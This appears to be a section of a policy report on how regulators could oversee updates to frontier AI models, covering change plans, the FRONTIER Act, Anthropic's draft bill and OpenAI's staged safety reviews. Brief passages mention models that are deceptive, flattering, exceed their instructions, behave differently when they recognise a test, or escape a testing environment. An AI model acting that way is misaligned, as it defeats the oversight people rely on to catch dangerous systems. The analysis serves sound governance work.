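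Another open question is whether AI systems could do some of the monitoring. If a manufacturer used the same AI judge to choose an update and to check that it is safe, the judge's mistakes would affect both steps. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change an AI judge has selected under a plan. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is still at an early stage and that its proposal needs testing.

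### The EU's rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring and in some products covered by safety law. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

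Article 43 applies this to systems that keep learning after they are on the market. If the provider determined a change in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment, the change is not a substantial modification and doesn't need another assessment. Unlike an FDA plan, this doesn't always require an authority's approval, because providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves.

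These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

EU medical device law has its own test for significant changes and does not yet provide for change plans, though a proposed reform would add them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose AI never changes. Frontier models fall under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI, so Article 43 would cover such a model only as part of a high-risk system.

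### A change plan for a frontier model

Suppose an authority approves a frontier model together with a change plan. Under the plan, the developer may train the approved model further, make a smaller version that imitates it, or alter its safeguards. It may release the result at once if the model stays within limits on three tests of dangerous abilities and its safeguards pass the same test as before. A model from a new training run always needs a full review. The figures in this example are invented:

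| Test | Approved model | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network break-ins completed | 12% | At most 20% |
| Score on a biological weapons test | 30% | At most 35% |
| AI research tasks completed without help | 15% | At most 25% |
| Disguised harmful requests refused | 96% | At least 95% |

Over the following months, the developer prepares four releases:

| Release | Break-ins | Biology | AI research | Refusals | Result |
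|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper version | 8% | 24% | 10% | 95% | Release at once |
| Safeguard fix | 12% | 30% | 15% | 98% | Release at once |
| Extra training in coding | 23% | 31% | 21% | 96% | Full review |
| New training run | 18% | 33% | 22% | 97% | Full review |

The cheaper version is less capable than the approved model, so the main risk is that shrinking the model weakened its safeguards. The refusal test checks for that. The safeguard fix benefits most from the plan, because if someone finds a phrase that gets past the model's filter, a 30-day review would leave the filter open to attack in the meantime.

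Extra training in coding is a listed change, but it made the model better at breaking into networks than the plan allows. The new training run is within every limit but still fails, because the four tests cover only abilities that somebody thought to measure. For an update to the approved model, the authority can rely on its original review as well as the tests, but that review is much less informative about a model trained from scratch.

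A plan like this would reduce the number of full reviews. If plans had covered every release after the first in each model family, the 13 flagships of 2025 would have needed only seven full reviews. The actual number would probably have been higher, because some of the later flagships would have exceeded a limit.

The limits must also allow for chance. Suppose the break-in test has 100 tasks and a model passes if it completes no more than 20. An updated model that completes 25% of such tasks on average still has a 15% chance of passing. If the developer can run the test five times and report the best result, that chance rises to 55%. The plan should therefore count every attempt, including those on versions the developer discarded.

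Lowering the pass mark to 13 would cut the chance of passing to under 5% for any model whose true rate is 20% or more. But the approved model, with a true rate of 12%, would fail the test about three times in ten. With 1,000 tasks, a pass mark of 178 would give the same protection, and the approved model would almost never fail. A plan that allows modest improvements therefore needs large tests, and the developer must not have trained on the answers. An authority could ensure this by keeping some of the tasks secret.

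### Changes that nobody planned

The main objection to change plans is that they cover foreseen changes, whereas people worry most about unforeseen ones. A company that retrains a feeding-tube detector knows roughly what it will get, but a developer that trains a general-purpose model further may find that the model has learned something nobody intended. FDA officials have raised a related concern about narrower products. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on generative AI for mental health, asked how specific planned modifications can be "given the nature of the technology".

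In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company makes software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the company discovers that the software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the company must make a new submission before adding this use.

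In that example, the company comes forward because it wants to advertise the new ability. Medical devices have a stated purpose, and a hospital has little reason to use one for something its maker does not mention. Frontier models have no such narrow purpose. If extra training made a model better at designing pathogens, the ability would be dangerous even if the developer never mentioned it, because users could discover it.

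Defenders of change plans can reply that a plan only has to detect what training has done, not predict it, and send the model to full review if it crosses a limit. In the worked example, the plan detected that the coding update was unexpectedly good at breaking into networks. The reply works for known dangers with good tests, but not for a danger that nobody has thought of testing for, or for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

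Two of OpenAI's models show how much depends on the choice of tests. The GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 was too flattering, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026, was too deceptive and too willing to exceed its instructions. The four tests in the example measure none of these faults, so both models could have qualified for immediate release. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release by testing its behaviour, and a plan could require such tests too.

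An authority would need the power to add such tests to existing plans whenever it learned of a new danger. In EU crop approval, new requirements can delay a product that is already under review. For AI models, new requirements could apply only from the next update, so that the approved model stayed on sale while the developer ran the extra test.

A plan could also look for surprises in general. Before training, the developer would predict the new model's scores on, say, 50 ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, and any score outside its predicted range would lead to a closer look. The ranges would have to be wide. If each range had a 95% chance of containing the score and the results were independent, about 92% of normal updates would have at least one score outside its range. With a 99.9% chance for each range, only about 5% would. But wider ranges miss more real surprises, and a new ability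 might not affect any of the 50 scores.

Because some dangers will get past any set of tests, it matters whether the developer can undo an update. A developer cannot undo an open-weight release, so a cautious authority might exclude such releases from change plans or set stricter limits for them.

### Improvements that leave the weights alone

A developer can also make a model more capable without retraining it, by giving it new tools or letting it reason for longer. A plan that defined changes only by their effect on the weights would not cover these improvements. The FDA's discussion paper avoids this problem by proposing to test the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, including its instructions, information sources and safeguards.

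For a frontier model, the plan could list the approved tools and cap the computing power per task. The developer would run the tests with all those tools and at that cap. Suppose the model completes 12% of the simulated break-ins with $100 of computing for each, and its score rises by four percentage points whenever the budget doubles. It would reach the 20% limit at $400. The developer could then offer any budget up to $400 under the plan, but an $800 version would complete 24% and need a full review, even though its weights would be the same ones the authority had approved.

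Customers can get around a limit on each task by trying repeatedly. If the model had the same 12% chance of breaking into a target at every attempt, it would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real targets vary, and some would resist any number of attempts, so the gain would usually be smaller. Still, the developer should test what a persistent user can achieve with many attempts, and watch for accounts that make them.

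Customers also connect models to their own tools. An outsider might write a program that makes a year-old model far better at finding security flaws, and the model could exceed its limit even though the developer had changed nothing. A plan that requires tests only before an update would miss this. The developer would also have to repeat the tests regularly with the best publicly available tools, much as the FDA's paper suggests for medical devices. The authority would need the power to restrict a model that had passed when it was new.

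## Continuous review of the developer

*Continuous review* also removes the full review that a change plan still requires for each new training run. An authority, or an inspector it has licensed, permanently oversees the developer through audits, access to the developer's systems and regular reports. The developer can release new models without asking permission each time, so an ordinary release has no approval lag. But the authority may not see a model before the public does, so it has to find dangerous models quickly and be able to stop them.

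### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can rarely do anything that makes it riskier, so it makes sense to judge the product. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and a developer may use a faulty model to train other models or to guard its own network.

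Regulating the company also makes the definition of a new model less important. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it trains, stores or deploys. It would also report any decision likely to make a system much more capable or dangerous, whether the developer calls the result a new model or an update. Someone would still have to judge what counts as "major", but a developer would gain nothing by presenting a new model as an update.

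A review of one model at a time could miss risks that do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. A powerful model with no knowledge of pathogens could also become dangerous when it works with a weaker one that has that knowledge.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts have ways of dealing with this, and that it would be obvious in such a small industry. The second, which they find harder, is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from companies too small for the law to cover. They admit that they have no very good answer to it.

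Their argument does not show that approval gates are unnecessary. They take no position on how strict the rules should be. Their options range from simple disclosure to the regime for nuclear power plants, which need both operating licences and constant inspection.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending, would turn much of this approach into law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). One of them, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Another, Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill imperfect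 but a step in the right direction. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which provided for audits twice a year. The draft's transparency and auditing rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The July version has no expiry date and splits outside checks into a yearly audit and a separate, more frequent assessment.

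Under the July bill, a large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, its own rules for handling catastrophic risks. The framework covers how the company tests for these risks, protects its model weights, and decides whether to release a model or let staff use it. The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements, and the company must follow the rules it has published. The company can make significant changes to them without permission, but must publish its reasons within 30 days.

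Each year an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted records, and the company publishes the report with sensitive parts removed. Because the audit holds the company to its own promises, a company that promised little could pass easily.

When a developer of any size releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it has to publish a transparency report that includes its risk assessments and their results. It can publish the report on the day of release, and nobody has to approve it. The bill defines a modification as substantial if it significantly changes how the developer deploys a model, such as by adding a feature or releasing the weights, and makes a new risk assessment necessary.

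Very large developers must also hire an *independent verification organisation* licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, which the yearly audit does not do. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier has access to staff, systems and records, and its work covers internal use as well as public releases. It reports to the government and the company at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favourable finding. The company then describes how it will fix any problems, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether the fixes will be enough.

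If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

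The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

The bill leaves a gap for models that are not safe enough but don't threaten an imminent catastrophe. A verifier can call a company's safeguards inadequate and recommend changes, but the secretary can't issue an emergency order on that ground alone. Whether the company has to make the changes would depend largely on regulations the Commerce Department has yet to write. A deceptive model like GPT-6.1 Astra could fall into this gap.

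### One model, from training to an emergency order

Suppose a very large developer trains a new model while the law is fully in force. The dates below are invented, but the time limits come from the bill.

| Day | What happens | What could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training starts | The company's own rules, or an emergency order |
| 100 | Staff start using the model | The same |
| 160 | The public gets access, and the company publishes its report | The same |
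| 190 | The company gives the model a new tool and publishes another report | The same |
| 200 | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The company, if it acts voluntarily |
| 203 | The verifier refers the case, and the secretary issues a provisional order | The order, as soon as the company receives it |
| 248 | The provisional order ends, and a final order replaces it | The final order |
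| 338 | The final order ends | A renewed order, if the risk remains |

The secretary could suspend the model at any stage, even during training, but has to know about the danger first. Before launch, that information would come mainly from the verifier and the company. Large developers send the government a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months, so a model that staff started using just after one summary might not appear in another until day 190, a month after its launch. The company must also report a serious incident, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours.

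The wait between the verifier's finding and the order could be longer than three days, because the bill sets no deadline for the secretary to act. The secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent.

The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If both take all the time allowed, the decision comes on day 243, five days before the provisional order ends. Until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company that had done nothing wrong could lose its best product for more than six weeks before it could ask a judge to examine the evidence.

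A company that fixes the problem may be able to return its model to the market sooner. If it removed the dangerous tool on day 210 and asked the secretary to lift the order, it would have an answer by day 224. But if it could not find a fix, the two orders would keep the model off the market for 135 days, longer than most flagships stayed current in 2025. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover new versions made by training the suspended model further, so the company could not avoid the suspension by releasing such an update.

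The bill would also limit the kind of informal pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in June 2026, by making these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. An order under the bill would at least have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it.

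Verification would start slowly. The Commerce Department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers have a year to hire a verifier once the department has licensed one that has room for clients. If the department used the full 180 days and issued a licence immediately afterwards, developers could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire a verifier. At the 2025 pace, OpenAI or Anthropic would release about eight flagship models in that time.

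### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed its own version of continuous review. In June 2026 it called on Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices.

The draft uses roughly the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act. It also relies on outside evaluators, whom developers may pay as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results. Evaluators who find an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

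But the evaluators would only have to register. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that they would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

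The two bills also differ on who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can act first and a court can review the final order later. Under Anthropic's draft, the department has to persuade a federal court before it can block a model. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

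Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse while letting courts act quickly in an emergency. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters would be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it later.

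Anthropic's worry about abuse is reasonable, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. But the company would also benefit from a law that made its models harder to block. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry by giving each order an end date and requiring the secretary to justify a provisional order with evidence if the company asks for a hearing. For a danger that could become irreversible within days, issuing the order before the hearing seems better, although it puts a lot of trust in one official.

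Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures to contain a model, and AI systems that do AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's limits on state law. Cimino said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators, which might partly make up for the missing licences.

### Versions already in use

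The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI already combines reports on individual models with continuing duties. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

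Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will come out within a month. Flagship models rarely stay current for six months, so updates made after a change matter more than scheduled ones.

OpenAI runs its own system, which it described on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. Before and during staff use, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse.

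OpenAI trains its research models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). No government procedure is likely to match that speed, so an emergency order will work best if the developer has already built a reliable way to switch its models off.

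The reviews rely on *safety cases*, structured arguments that use evidence to show that a risk is acceptable, which are also used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI said developers should have to write such documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

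OpenAI writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can reject its own model. But ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. A licensed verifier could check OpenAI's safety cases and repeat some of the tests, which would take much less time than starting from scratch.

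### Several models in one audit

OpenAI and Anthropic each released five flagships in 2025, so a yearly audit of either company would have covered all five at once. Reports every six months would also miss most flagships while they were current. If a flagship stays current for 66 days and its release date is unrelated to the reporting schedule, a six-monthly report has a 36% chance of coming out in that time, and a yearly audit has an 18% chance.

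Defenders of continuous review can answer that an audit examines procedures, which usually last longer than models. Such an audit is better at catching repeated failures than single lapses. Suppose an auditor closely examines two of the five releases, chosen at random. If the company skipped a required test for three of the five, the auditor has a 90% chance of examining at least one of them. If it skipped the test for only one, the chance falls to 40%, and the untested model could be the dangerous one.

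The FRONTIER Act lets the government ask the verifier for an extra assessment between scheduled reports after a major change, and it lets the verifier examine a model while it is still in training. This could be a considerable advantage over a separate review for each release. A permanent verifier could spend months before a launch developing the kind of experiments that Apollo Research had no time to develop for Claude Opus 4.6, and then reuse them for the next model.

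But the bill does not require the verifier to examine every model before release. A law could add this requirement without making developers wait for approval. The developer would have to give the verifier each flagship model a few weeks before launch, but could launch on schedule unless the secretary issued an order.

### Verifiers who depend on their clients

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company being checked hires the verifier. Suppose the verifier finds a serious problem and expects that the company will replace it with probability *q* if it reports the problem. If it keeps quiet, it expects to lose its licence with probability *r*. The client is worth *V* to the verifier, and all its licensed work is worth *W*. Keeping quiet pays if

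*qV* > *rW*.

A verifier with only one client has the most reason to keep quiet, because *V* and *W* are equal. If it expects a 50% chance of losing the client by reporting, silence is unprofitable only when the risk of losing its licence exceeds 50%. With five equally valuable clients, a risk of just over 10% is enough. Few companies are large enough to need a verifier, so most verifiers would probably have few clients. The calculation leaves out professional pride and the wish to prevent a disaster, which would make many people report anyway.

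The bill tries to discourage verifiers from staying silent about problems. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The government could also order a new assessment to check earlier findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

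Victims of an AI disaster could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, not for carelessness. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for a poor assessment.

A simpler remedy would be for the government to choose each company's verifier and pay it from a levy on developers. A company could then no longer punish an unwelcome report by switching verifiers. An article in Lawfare defends another approach, a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal its decisions to a government agency and then to a federal court. The article argues that careful design can prevent the industry from controlling such a body. Without that protection, developers would influence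 a single organisation instead of individual verifiers.

### Weights that nobody can recall

An emergency order can stop a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. It doesn't bind a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. The order also covers modified versions of the model, but that helps only if the order binds the person modifying it.

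A fast verifier would not solve this problem. If a developer published weights on Monday and the verifier found a catastrophic risk on Tuesday, the government could stop further downloads from the developer's site that day, but people could keep sharing the copies they already had. The bill counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, but it requires only a report, which can be published at the same time as the weights.

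One answer is to keep an approval gate only for steps that a developer can't reverse. A developer could offer a new model through its own service immediately, but would need permission to publish the weights. This gate would not have delayed any of the 13 flagships that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025, because none of them had open weights. It would delay companies that publish the weights of their best models, and customers who need to run a model on their own computers.

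The wait could also produce useful evidence. Suppose the developer must offer the model through its own service for 90 days before it can publish the weights, and users and researchers take 30 days on average to discover a hidden danger. If their chance of discovering it is the same each day, they have a 95% chance of finding it within the 90 days. They would not find dangers that appear only after someone removes the safeguards or trains the model further, so the authority or a verifier would have to try both before giving permission.

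Steps other than publishing weights can also be irreversible. If a model on a company's own servers tells a user how to make a biological weapon, the user can keep the explanation after the company switches the model off. A model that escapes during training could do lasting damage before anyone has considered releasing it. A permission requirement for irreversible steps might therefore have to cover some public services and training runs, and each addition would bring back some of the delay that continuous review was meant to avoid. The authority could limit the delay by requiring permission only for models that had shown a particular danger in testing.

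An American gate or order would do little about weights that a foreign company published abroad. To prepare for a world in which dangerous abilities are widespread, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They expect this to require wide use of frontier models for defence.
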